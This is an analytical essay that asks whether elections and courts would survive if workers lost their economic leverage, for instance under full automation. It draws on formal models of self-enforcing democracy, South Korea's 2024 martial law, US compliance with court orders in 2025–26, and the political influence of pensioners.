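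Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that the decline of unions accounted for between a fifth and a third of the growth in American wage inequality from 1973 to 2007. Bogg and Estlund, in Verfassungsblog, suggest that this decline may also have encouraged ethno-nationalist politics among working-class voters. Huber and Stephens offer the explanation that people who lose out in the new economy often have no connection to a union, and right-wing populists offer them another sense of belonging. This is plausible, but people who lost secure jobs often lost their union at the same time, so it is hard to tell which loss changed their politics.

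Churches and tenants' associations can also drive people to the polls, but unions had advantages that would be hard to replace. They met their members every day at work and often collected dues straight from their wages. An organization of people without jobs would have to find its members one by one and persuade them to pay dues from whatever income they had.

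## Why losers accept election results

No authority above a national government can make it hold an election or leave office after losing one. Political scientists therefore look for conditions under which an election is self-enforcing, meaning that the losers obey because obeying serves them better than resisting. The loser may be a president who wants to stay in office, or a group of rich people whose taxes a poorer majority has just voted to raise. The main theories differ over what the losers have to fear if they resist, which is sometimes a strike but can also be a riot, a civil war or life under a dictator.

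### Waiting for another turn

Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) compares elections to repeated coin tosses, each deciding who governs until the next. The loser might gain by fighting now, but fighting would also harm them, and if they have a fair chance of winning next time, they may do better by waiting. The winner holds the next election because canceling it would lead the loser to fight.

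Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, puts a version of this argument into a formula. Each side accepts elections if

chance of winning elections ≥ chance of winning a fight × share of income that survives the fight

Suppose a party of the rich wins 30% of elections but would win 60% of fights. If a fight destroyed 60% of the country's income, fighting would be worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of that income to the party, less than the 30% it expects from elections, so it accepts elections. If a fight destroyed only 20%, fighting would be worth 48%, and the party would fight. Strikes against the new regime would add to the destruction, but so would shelling, sanctions or capital flight.

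This doesn't explain why countries vote instead of tossing a coin. Przeworski suggests that an election shows each side how many people it would face in a fight. He concedes that votes stop measuring military strength once war becomes professional and technical, though they still show who would rebel and over what. Rich democracies replaced most of their conscripts with professional soldiers decades ago, and losers there still accept the results. Either the size of each side still matters in some other way, such as in street protests, or fear of being outnumbered in a fight was never the main reason losers accept results.

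There is better evidence that taking turns in office matters. Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and most likely to last when the head of government changes every two to five years. But some of those parties may have won their seats because democracy was already failing.

### Having too much to lose

Przeworski's *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005) offers a theory of why democracy is fragile in poor countries and secure in rich ones. Parties propose ways to redistribute income, see the election result, and then either comply or fight for a dictatorship. As in Boix's theory, an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Dictatorship also does harm that money doesn't reduce. In Fearon's account of the model, this harm is the physical insecurity everyone suffers without elections.

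Suppose a person's well-being is −1/y, where y is income in thousands of dollars. The losers of an election would keep 80% of average income after taxes, and could get 120% by seizing power. If y is now the average income, they would gain

1/(0.8y) − 1/(1.2y) ≈ 0.417/y

If living under a dictatorship makes election losers worse off by 0.05, they stop wanting to seize power once average income exceeds about $8,300. The last column of the table shows the lowest income the losers would accept rather than fight.

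| Average income | Gain from seizing power | Do losers obey? | Smallest income they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.208 | No | $2,100 |
| $5,000 | 0.083 | No | $4,600 |
| $20,000 | 0.021 | Yes | $10,900 |
| $50,000 | 0.008 | Yes | $15,000 |

A rich country can therefore redistribute more than a poor one without endangering its elections. But the same arithmetic applies when the losers are poor, so in the country with an average income of $50,000, they would obey a government that left them $15,000 each.

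This model does not rely on strikes, so it is the strongest theoretical case that elections could survive after workers lose their leverage. But its result depends heavily on the formula for well-being. Under another common formula, the logarithm of income, each 1% rise in income adds the same amount of well-being. The gain from seizing power is then about 0.405 at every level of income, so greater wealth does not protect elections. Fearon also objects that if everyone dislikes life without elections, the model explains democracy by assuming that people prefer it.

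Owners do have more concrete reasons to be wary of dictators. Przeworski (2004) points out in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* that property owners who call in the army for protection have no defense against it. Parts of Brazilian business were much friendlier to democracy in the mid-1970s than at the time of the 1964 coup, because they felt threatened by the generals' plans to expand the state. This danger would remain without workers, and could even be greater if a ruler no longer needed owners to invest and employ people.

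### The record of breakdowns

Boix counts 69 democracies that became dictatorships between 1800 and 2007, including Germany in 1933 and Chile in 1973. Half of these breakdowns happened in countries with incomes per head below $2,500 (in 1996 dollars), another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000.

Przeworski calculated the yearly risk between 1950 and 1999, using 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices:

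| Income per head | Risk of breakdown each year | Expected life of a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.9% | 11 years |
| $1,001–$3,000 | 3.7% | 27 years |
| $3,001–$6,055 | 1.6% | 61 years |
| Over $6,055 | No breakdowns | "forever" |

The last income limit is Argentina's level when its army took power in 1976. Thirty-five democracies had spent a combined 1,000 years or so above that level, and none fell. At the risk in the row just below, about 16 of them should have fallen, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. But "forever" is too strong, because if the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no breakdowns in 1,000 years. At that risk, a democracy would have roughly a one-in-four chance of falling within a century.

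Why wealth protects democracy is less clear. SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* calls the existing answers "mainly speculative". Nearly all of these countries got rich by employing most of their adults, often in skilled jobs and in cities where people could organize. So we can't tell from their record whether losers accepted election results because they were rich or because they faced workers who were hard to replace.

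Wealth also seems to protect dictatorships. Singapore's dictatorship survived at an income of $18,300, and Przeworski found that economic growth, if anything, made dictatorships more secure. This makes sense if people in a rich country have too much to lose by fighting for either democracy or dictatorship. Boix and Stokes find instead that development makes a transition to democracy considerably more likely. If Przeworski is right, a rich country that lost its elections after full automation could not expect its wealth to bring them back.

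Later cases have weakened the pattern. Thailand's army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, when the country was, by a rough conversion, about as rich as Argentina in 1976 or somewhat richer. In 2020 V-Dem, a Swedish research project that rates political systems, stopped counting Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary's income was far above the old limits. Its elected leaders had weakened the checks on their own power without a coup, while still holding elections.

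Wealth seems to protect much less against this kind of decline. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studied 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, and found that inequality was a strong predictor of erosion and income per head a weak one. Its simplest model gives a yearly risk of erosion of 4% for a country with Sweden's level of inequality, 8.4% for one with the United States' level, and 31% for one with South Africa's.

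This seems to contradict a finding Boix cites from his work with Beramendi and Stegmueller, that high development cancels the harm inequality does to democracy, but the two studies measure different things. Rau and Stokes count countries whose governments weakened courts, legislatures and fair elections, and in many of these countries voters could still remove the government. Both findings could be true if great national wealth makes a coup unattractive to elites but does little to stop voters in an unequal country from electing a leader who attacks the rules. Full automation could bring both very high incomes and extreme inequality, a combination with few historical examples.

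### When a coup pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add coups to their theory of the franchise. Elites can always take power back, but the turmoil costs them part of that year's income. They stage a coup if

taxes avoided while they hold power > income lost in the coup

Coups are more tempting in a recession, when there is less income to lose. The coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 all came in hard economic times. But recessions also bring crowds back onto the streets, so elites who seize power expect to hold it only until the next recession.

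Suppose democratic taxes cost the rich 10% of their income, recessions come in one year out of five and cut incomes by 10%, and the rich value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In Acemoglu and Robinson's formulas, a coup during a recession then saves the rich about 39% of that year's income. Democracy is secure if a coup would cost them more than this. If it would cost between 22% and 39%, voters can prevent it by cutting taxes in recessions, so elections continue but the rich pay less. If it would cost less than 22%, even abolishing the tax during the recession wouldn't stop the coup.

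In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, as in Boix's theory, strikes are only one of the things that could make a coup costly. Unlike in Przeworski's model, a coup is just as attractive if everyone's income doubles, because the taxes and the cost of a coup double too. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that rich democracies survive for other reasons, such as milder recessions and large cities, where poorer people have more power.

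They also expect democracy to be harder to secure in countries that depend on natural resources. Taxing oil does little damage to production, so voters choose higher taxes and elites have more to gain from a coup.

Giving poorer people land or education can make democracy safer, because voters in a more equal country have less reason to tax the rich heavily. But elites may stage a coup before the transfer takes effect. Land reform helped to provoke the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. After the coup in Chile, 43% of the land that President Salvador Allende's government had expropriated went back to its former owners or otherwise left the reform. A law to give every citizen a share of the machines would create a similar danger between the vote and the transfer.

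### Agreeing on when to resist

Even a population that could easily bring down its ruler may fail to do so if people can't agree on when to act. In a 1997 model of this problem by the political scientist Barry Weingast, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can stay in power with the support of only one. The ruler might take $30 from one group and give $10 of it to the other. Resisting costs each group $5 and works only if both take part. The favored group will keep its $10 and not resist unless it expects to be the next victim and to need the other group's help.

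A constitution can solve this problem by giving both groups the same definition of a violation. If everyone agrees that canceling an election is a violation, people will resist it even when it helps their own party, because they expect others to do the same for them. Polarization makes this harder, since each side may think that keeping the other out of office is worth breaking a rule.

In Weingast's model, a ruler needs the support of at least one group, whether or not its members have jobs. This dependence is broader than labor leverage, but a ruler with a fully automated state and army might not need any group's support.

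Fearon asks why people who can threaten a ruler with revolt need elections, when they could use that threat to demand good policies directly. He points out that in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a dictator who set the tax that the middle voter wanted would do just as well as an election. His answer is that each citizen sees only a small part of what the government does. I may know that my road has potholes, but not whether yours does, or whether you are angry enough to march. Everyone knows the date of a scheduled election, so if the ruler cancels it or blatantly steals it, everyone sees the violation at once and can expect others to react. The election result also combines millions of private judgments into a public one.

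Elections can also save citizens from unnecessary revolts. Suppose bad luck prevents even an honest ruler from delivering benefits one year in ten. Citizens can't tell bad luck from theft, so without elections they have to revolt after every bad year to keep the ruler honest. With elections, they can vote the ruler out instead, and revolt only if the ruler refuses to leave.

If rulers value next year's income at 90% of this year's, citizens can get an honest ruler to hand over at most $81 of the $100 available each year. The ruler keeps the other $19 a year, with a 90% chance of staying in office each time, which is worth the same as stealing the $100 and losing power. Citizens receive the $81 in nine years out of ten, or $72.90 a year on average. If each revolt costs $20, revolting once a decade would reduce this to $70.90. Avoiding revolts therefore saves only $2 a year in this example,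 but it would save much more if a revolt meant a civil war.

Fearon thinks the timing of democratization supports his emphasis on coordination. The share of the world's countries that were democracies rose from about one-third to almost one-half between 1989 and 1992. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that so many countries crossed some threshold of income or equality at the same moment, and people probably learned from protests elsewhere that rulers could fall. But some dictators may also have lost foreign support when the Cold War ended, so the timing isn't proof.

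Fearon acknowledges that the theory is weaker when a ruler rigs elections a little at a time, because people never get one obvious moment to resist. Independent observers can help by announcing that a government has cheated. In Ukraine in 2004, reports from domestic and foreign monitors helped set off mass protests that ended with the governing side out of power.

### South Korea's martial law

In April 2024, South Korea's opposition won a large majority in the National Assembly. It then fought President Yoon Suk Yeol over the budget and impeached several of his officials. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, Yoon declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of anti-state activities. A military decree banned strikes, rallies and all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control.

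The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so lawmakers rushed to the chamber that night. Police sealed the gates, briefly let lawmakers through, then sealed the gates again. Some lawmakers climbed the fence, including the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, who filmed himself doing it. Thousands of people gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles.

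Special forces landed by helicopter more than an hour after the declaration, partly because officers responsible for Seoul's airspace had refused to let them through. Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, while parliamentary staff piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. They included 18 from Yoon's own party, whose leader had opposed martial law soon after the declaration. The troops withdrew, and Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

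The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had called and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The soldiers didn't do it. A colonel from the capital's garrison testified that he had told troops heading to parliament not to cross the bridge that leads to it.

On December 7, an attempt to impeach President Yoon failed because nearly all of his party's lawmakers boycotted the vote. They were more willing to condemn martial law than to lose the presidency. After a week of huge demonstrations, enough of them changed their minds for the impeachment to pass with 204 votes, four more than it needed. A Gallup Korea poll found that about three-quarters of South Koreans supported impeachment.

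When investigators came to arrest Yoon on January 3, 2025, his guards and some soldiers blocked them. On January 15 most of the guards stood aside. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on April 4, and Lee won the election to replace him in June. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

Labor leverage played little part in this, since parliament had voted before the unions called their general strike. Workers at Hyundai, the country's largest carmaker, stopped work for a few hours on December 5 and again on December 6, which can't have hurt the government much. Union members also joined the demonstrations, and their numbers and organization there probably mattered more than the lost production.

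Reluctant officers and soldiers were probably indispensable. The lawmakers needed about two and a half hours to assemble and vote, and determined troops could have emptied the chamber before then. The crowd helped by obstructing the troops and making it clear that clearing the building could mean hurting people on camera. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders. Because of the constitution, everyone knew that the vote mattered, and the soldiers had a lawful reason to leave once parliament had voted. The court's ruling mattered later, after parliament had survived the night.

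Weingast's and Fearon's theories fit these events best. Yoon tried to silence a parliament that voters had chosen eight months before, though he didn't cancel an election. He did it in one sudden public act that even members of his own party could see was a violation. The case fits less well with the idea that losers in rich countries have too much to lose, because South Korea's income was about $36,000 per head and Yoon tried anyway. A theory about parties and classes may not predict the behavior of one isolated president. Wealth could still help explain why so few people joined him. The currency fell to a two-year low within hours, and business owners had little to gain from a president in conflict with parliament.

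### If rebellion became hopeless

South Korea's soldiers and police were human, but if machines could defeat any uprising in a very rich country, the theories would give quite different forecasts.

In the turn-taking theory, elites who were certain to win a fight that destroyed 5% of income would accept elections only if they expected to win at least 95% of them. They might still hold elections but control the outcome. High incomes wouldn't change this, because only the odds of winning and the share of income destroyed matter.

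In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the crowds would no longer return in the next recession, so a coup would let elites stop paying democratic taxes for good. With the numbers used above, the saving would rise from 39% to about 108% of a year's income, and the rich would gain from a coup even if it wiped out everything they earned that year. Voters could protect their elections only by keeping taxes on the rich very low. If they took 1% of rich people's income instead of 10%, a coup would save the rich only about 11% of a year's income, and modest disruption would deter it.

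Przeworski's 2005 model gives much more reason for hope. If well-being is −1/y, where y is a person's income in thousands of dollars, even unlimited wealth would add only 1.25 divided by average income to the well-being of someone who already had 80% of average income. A loss of 0.05 in well-being under dictatorship would therefore deter elites from taking everything once average income passed $25,000. But the loss has to fall on the people who would run the dictatorship. If machine guards made them safe and cut the loss to 0.001, they would be tempted until average income reached $1.25 million. People who want power for its own sake might be tempted at any income.

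In Fearon's models, a large enough revolt always removes the ruler. Without that assumption, everyone would still notice a canceled election, but the ruler could ignore their anger and concede nothing. Elections could then matter only to people who could still remove a ruler. Fearon notes that a faction or a branch of government can take the citizens' place in his model, so rival owners, or the engineers who maintain the machines, might treat a stolen election as a signal to act. Owners might also want elected government because it protects their property, as Ansell and Samuels (2018) argue. But a few thousand owners could coordinate just as well around an election in which only they took part.

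## What constitutions and courts add

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, doubted that written limits alone could restrain power. In *Federalist No. 48* (1788), he warned against trusting these "parchment barriers". Most American state constitutions had relied on them, yet the state legislatures kept taking more power. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson that year, he wrote that "the real power lies in the majority of the Community", so written rights would fail whenever most people strongly opposed them. If automation took this power away from the majority, ordinary voters would have to rely on written limits for their own protection.

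Levinson (2011) asks in *Parchment and Politics* why powerful people obey rules they could break. Courts are only part of the answer, because powerful people must also be willing to obey the courts. Levinson quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Madison proposed giving power to officials whose own interests would lead them to defend the constitution. But Levinson points out that Madison never explained why his opponents would leave those offices alone, since a general who can ignore a ban on censorship can probably close the parliament too.

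### Why powerful people obey judges

One explanation is that politicians protect courts as insurance. A party that expects to lose office one day may want judges who can restrain its successors, even if the same judges restrain it now. Tom Ginsburg developed this theory in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). He argued that South Korea got a powerful constitutional court in the late 1980s because no party could be sure of winning the coming elections. Taiwan's court was weaker while a single party dominated. The South Korean court removed President Yoon in 2025.

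Suppose a party would gain $30 million by ignoring the judges in each term it governs, and lose $40 million in each term its opponents govern and ignore them. If the party expects to win half of future elections, it would lose an average of $5 million a term once both sides ignored the judges. If it values each term at 90% of the one before, these future losses add up to $45 million, which is more than the $30 million it would gain by defying the judges now. But if it expects to win 60% of elections, it gains both now and later by defying the judges.

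This insurance doesn't depend on workers, but it requires elections that the governing party could lose. Levinson suggests that this is why secure majorities in Congress attacked the Supreme Court after the Civil War and during the New Deal. Courts can therefore help keep elections honest only while elections are honest enough that politicians might lose and so have a reason to keep the courts. A party that could use machines to stay in power permanently would not need this insurance.

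Courts also seem to have some support that the theory doesn't explain. In 1937, Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add friendly justices to the Supreme Court failed, even though he was hugely popular and his party dominated Congress. Surveys find that Americans will defend the court's independence even when they dislike particular rulings. Levinson cautions that nobody knows how far this support goes, and the court soon came into line with Roosevelt's coalition.

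Rules also gain supporters who depend on them, such as the networks that British parties built after the 1867 reform. Advocacy groups spend years learning to win in court, and that work would be wasted if courts lost their power. Extending the vote creates especially strong defenders, because neither new voters nor the politicians they elect will vote to take it away. But Levinson notes that this protects the vote only within a working democracy. A ruler who stops relying on votes can take the vote away by other means. The rich can use the same process by spending their gains to defend the rules that made them rich.

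A third mechanism depends on what officials expect of one another. Imagine a treasury official whose minister tells her to spend money that a court has frozen. If she expects the bank to reject the payment and the auditor to report it, she will refuse. If she expects everyone else to obey the minister, refusing would only lose her the job without stopping the payment. Obedience to the courts can last for generations and then collapse quickly, because each time an official refuses or gives in, it changes what the next one expects. As in Weingast's account of citizens resisting a ruler, a clear public ruling helps people act together. This protection could survive if most people lost their jobs, but not if software that the minister controls replaced the official, the banker and the auditor.

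The legal scholar Josh Chafetz replied to Levinson that people may also obey a constitution because they think they ought to. That motive is hard to separate from self-interest, because an official who believes in the rules also has good reason to expect that colleagues believe in them.

### Rights that have organizations behind them

The best evidence on whether written rights change what governments do comes from Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They recorded which rights appeared in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Over eleven-year periods, they compared violations before and after a country added a right with violations in countries that had not added it. They also surveyed about 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries and studied five countries closely.

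The right to unionize, the right to form political parties and freedom of religion improved after countries wrote them into their constitutions. Free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture and the rights to education and health care did not. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to who exercises each right. One person can speak freely, but forming a union or a party takes a group. Organizations can persuade their members that the government has crossed a line and assure them that others will join a protest.

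In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, Linos explains why Chilton and Versteeg don't count newspapers, schools and hospitals among these organizations. Unions, parties and churches offer concrete benefits mainly to their members, which helps them keep a loyal following. A campaign against torture mostly helps strangers, so it has to rely on people who care about the cause.

Two experiments suggest that public opinion alone does little to protect constitutional rights. Chilton and Versteeg told some people in Turkey that a ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause, and told some Americans that torturing terrorism suspects violated the Bill of Rights. This information barely changed support for either measure.

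The comparison between countries is less conclusive than an experiment. For example, a government may add a right to unionize because unions are already growing stronger. Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, calls the evidence the strongest so far on whether constitutional rights work, but warns against treating the results as settled until other researchers replicate them. He also describes a separate study by Chilton and Versteeg, which used weaker methods and found little evidence that independent courts improve respect for rights.

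If these findings are right, the decline of unions weakens the protection of rights as well as workers' bargaining position. The right to unionize loses the organizations that defend it, and other rights lose the support of organizations that could mobilize mass protests. Parties and churches could continue without labor leverage, because people don't need jobs to belong to them. But members who lived on state payments might be afraid to oppose the government.

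Chilton and Versteeg did not test the right to vote. It seems to fall between their two groups of rights, since each person votes alone but parties lose their purpose if nobody can vote. Their results suggest that the right would be safest where several parties have members across the country, and less safe where parties are little more than a candidate and a few donors.

Even organized groups can't always win. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down but can't stop one determined to repress people. Delay may save an election if it gives officers and lawmakers time to choose a side, as it did in Seoul, but it is less useful against a ruler who can wait.

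### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long enough to protect anyone for generations. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and estimated that a typical one would last about nineteen years. They found that constitutions lasted longer if many groups had helped write them, if they were easier to amend and if they covered more subjects in detail. The US Constitution is short and very hard to amend, so its long life is a poor guide to how long other countries' constitutions will last.

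People can keep the vote even if their constitution does not last. France replaced its constitution in 1958 and kept universal suffrage, and Britain has never had a single written constitution. But a country that wrote economic rights into its constitution while workers still had leverage could not count on the text surviving a long transition to full automation, and later governments would need their own reasons to keep it.

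### Constitutions that protect elites from voters

A constitution can also protect the rich from the majority. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), found that most new democracies since the Second World War began under constitutions that the outgoing dictatorship had written. These democracies redistributed less than those that started with constitutions of their own. Strong elites might have resisted taxes under any constitution, so the constitutions may not fully explain the difference. But Albertus and Menaldo also found that countries tended to redistribute more after they replaced or heavily amended these constitutions.

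Chile's 1980 constitution is an example. Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship wrote it and had it approved in a plebiscite. When elections returned in December 1989, the center-left won the presidency and 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but nine appointed senators gave the right a majority in that chamber. Laws on schools, mining rights and elections needed the support of four-sevenths of the members of each chamber. Pinochet also remained commander of the army until 1998.

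An election law from the end of the dictatorship gave the right further protection. Each district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as the next list. A list with 34% of the vote could therefore win as many seats as one with 66%. The new government did raise the tax on company profits from 10% to 15% in 1990, but first it had to negotiate with part of the opposition.

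Chile abolished the appointed senators in 2005 and replaced the two-seat system in 2015. In November 2019, after weeks of mass protests and a general strike, the main parties agreed to let voters decide whether to write a new constitution. About 78% voted yes in 2020, but voters rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and a right-wing draft in 2023. The amended 1980 constitution was still in force in late 2026, by then partly because voters had rejected both drafts.

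Like mobile wealth in Boix's argument, protections of this kind may help elections survive by leaving the rich with less to fear from voters.

Judges can favor the rich in established democracies too. Levinson cites research suggesting that when the US Supreme Court has defied public opinion on issues such as free speech and school prayer, its decisions have matched the views of affluent and well-educated Americans. The court has also struck down limits on campaign spending and weakened the Voting Rights Act. An independent court may therefore protect an election from a president and still make it easier for wealthy people to influence the result.

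### American courts and the executive in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's second term has tested how far an executive will obey judges it disagrees with. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs, invalidating many of those Trump had introduced the year before. The majority included two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Trump ended those tariffs and announced new ones of 10% on all countries under a different law, according to another firm, Baker McKenzie (2026). He obeyed the ruling but kept much of the policy.

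Lower courts have had more trouble getting their orders obeyed. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of court records. In the administration's first 15 months, district judges found that it was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits over matters such as layoffs, spending cuts and deportations. That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent president.

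Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the judge could do about the violation, or both. The White House replied that higher courts had overturned unlawful rulings and that it would keep complying with lawful ones. But winning an appeal doesn't excuse earlier disobedience. In an order quoted by Just Security, a judge wrote that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) may challenge orders but has to follow them until a court overturns them.

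The government has seldom openly claimed a right to disobey court orders. Its lawyers usually argue that an order is narrower than the judge intended, or that it doesn't cover what their clients are doing. Deacon and Litman argue in *Legalistic Noncompliance* (2026) that this makes disobedience less noticeable to the public, while officials and judges still understand what is happening. If they are right, the tactic weakens the courts' power to coordinate resistance, because people don't see a clear violation. Its use also suggests that the administration still saw some disadvantage in open defiance.

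The largest set of violations comes from habeas cases, in which immigrants asked federal judges to rule on whether their detention was lawful. In April 2026, Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, counted 300 cases in which judges had found that the government had not fully followed an order. In 143 of them, officials filed a required document late or not at all. In 110 they did not release someone on time, and in eight they deported someone despite an order forbidding it. Some cases involved more than one kind of violation.

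By December the count had reached 1,444 cases (Pompilio, 2026, *1,444 Cases*). Immigrants had filed 100,793 habeas cases since January 2025, according to *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026). Dividing the first figure by the second would not give a rate of disobedience, because many cases never led to an order that officials could violate, and some violations never appeared in public records.

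In almost all of the first 300 cases, judges eventually got the government to comply, usually by issuing further orders or threatening fines and contempt. This is some evidence that courts can protect people who have no leverage of their own, since a detained immigrant can neither vote nor strike. But a government has far more reason to defy an order to hand over power than an order to release one person. Pompilio and Wittes also found that judges rarely punished anyone and often did not identify the officials responsible, so an official who broke an order had little to fear.

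Judges have reacted by trusting the government less. Courts normally assume that officials are acting properly, and *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents why they have stopped doing so. Some judges have gone further. In September 2026 a Trump-appointed judge again held the administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*). If the administration resisted a contempt order too, the judge would normally turn to the US marshals to enforce it, but they work for the Justice Department and so ultimately answer to the president.

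## Voters whose labor elites did not need

If the power of votes depends on labor leverage, people with little leverage should get little from voting. Retired people can't strike. Women in several countries won the vote without stopping work or fighting in a war. The rulers of some oil states need neither the labor nor the taxes of most of their citizens. None of these groups has lived in a fully automated economy, but they offer the most direct evidence of what votes can do when elites don't need the voters' work.

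### American pensioners

In the 1950s, older Americans were less active in politics than younger ones. Social Security, the federal pension program Congress created in 1935, covered only some of them and paid little. By the 1970s it reached nearly all older people and kept almost all of them out of poverty. By the early 1980s they voted, gave money to campaigns and contacted officials more than younger people did, according to political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*.

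Campbell thinks the program itself caused much of this change. In *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of her book *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), she argues that pensions gave older people a steady income, free time and an obvious stake in what the government did. Pensions also gave them a shared identity, which parties and groups such as AARP, the largest organization for older Americans, could use to mobilize them. Older people then protected the program, which in turn kept them politically active.

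Seniors were most active when politicians threatened their benefits. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's administration tried to cut benefits for people who retired early and to delay increases that kept pensions in line with prices. Seniors sent Congress large numbers of letters, and the administration soon dropped the proposals. *Participatory Reactions to Policy Threats* (Campbell 2003) used surveys from the 1980s and found that people wrote more when they had more to lose.

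The poor are usually less active in politics than the rich, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, reported that poorer seniors were more likely than richer ones to complain to officials about Social Security. The poorest two-fifths of seniors got more than 80% of their income from the program, while the richest fifth got 18%. Only about 10% of seniors had jobs, so their influence did not come from strikes. The finding about complaints relies on a survey of just 235 seniors, few of whom had complained at all.

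The history is also more complicated than Campbell's cycle suggests. Yellin's *Bringing the Constituents Back In* describes massive letter-writing campaigns about Social Security in the 1950s, when Congress was repeatedly expanding it. Ordinary people may therefore have helped create the generous program that later made seniors so active. People also don't always reward the politicians who help them. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that an earlier aid program for the elderly poor brought older Republicans to the polls in the 1930s and reduced Franklin Roosevelt's vote in counties that leaned Republican.

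In 2005, President George W. Bush tried to let younger workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private accounts. He had just won reelection and his party controlled Congress, but public disapproval of how he handled the issue rose from 48% to 64% between his State of the Union address and June. AARP spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the plan, and congressional leaders dropped it after Hurricane Katrina. According to Galston (2007), *Why President Bush's 2005 Social Security Initiative Failed*, people over 60 were about 17% of adults but 24% of voters in presidential elections.

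Pensioners were only one reason Bush's Social Security plan failed. Galston also blames united Democrats, divided Republicans and transition costs of at least $1 trillion. Bush had promised not to cut the benefits of people already retired, and young adults supported Social Security about as much as their parents did. Many of Social Security's defenders were therefore workers who expected to need it later.

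Seniors have lost some political fights, but they have rarely lost much. In 1983, when Social Security was about to run short of money, Congress raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but only for people then about 45 or younger. Retirees had to wait six extra months for an increase in their pensions, and the better-off began to pay tax on part of them. Most of the long-term cuts therefore fell on people who could still strike. They put up little resistance, probably because the effects were years away.

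It is less clear that pensioners can take money from the rich. American workers pay Social Security tax only on earnings up to a limit, which was $184,500 in 2026. Raising the limit had 60% support in 2005, according to Galston, but Bush did not propose it, and no later Congress has removed the limit. Pensioners have defended a large program that other people's wages mostly fund. Their success shows that voters without labor leverage can get a lot from an elected government, but it is weak evidence of whether they could make wealthy elites pay.

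Welfare recipients show that depending on the state doesn't always produce political influence. They also had votes and little leverage, but in the 1990s Congress ended their legal entitlement to benefits. Campbell attributes part of the difference to how the two programs worked. Everyone who had paid into Social Security got it by right, while welfare recipients had to answer a caseworker's personal questions and often concluded that officials would not listen to them. (Some countries once went further and barred people on poor relief from voting.)

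### Pensioners in Britain

In July 2024, soon after winning a large majority, Britain's Labour government restricted the winter fuel payment, a yearly £200 or £300 toward heating bills, to pensioners on low-income benefits. The number of pensioners receiving it fell from 10.8 million to about 1.5 million, according to The Independent. Labour then lost ground to the right-wing party Reform UK in local elections, and Cyprus Mail's *More UK pensioners will get winter fuel payments this year* (2025) reported that people cited the cut as one reason.

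In June 2025 the government restored the Winter Fuel Payment to everyone over pension age with an income of £35,000 or less, about nine million people in England and Wales. This cost around £1.25 billion, according to the press release *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter*, and left the government with savings of only £450 million. The next general election was up to four years away, and nobody had gone on strike. Fear of losing that election was enough to change the policy, as Boix's theory predicts, though the sum was small for a government to give up.

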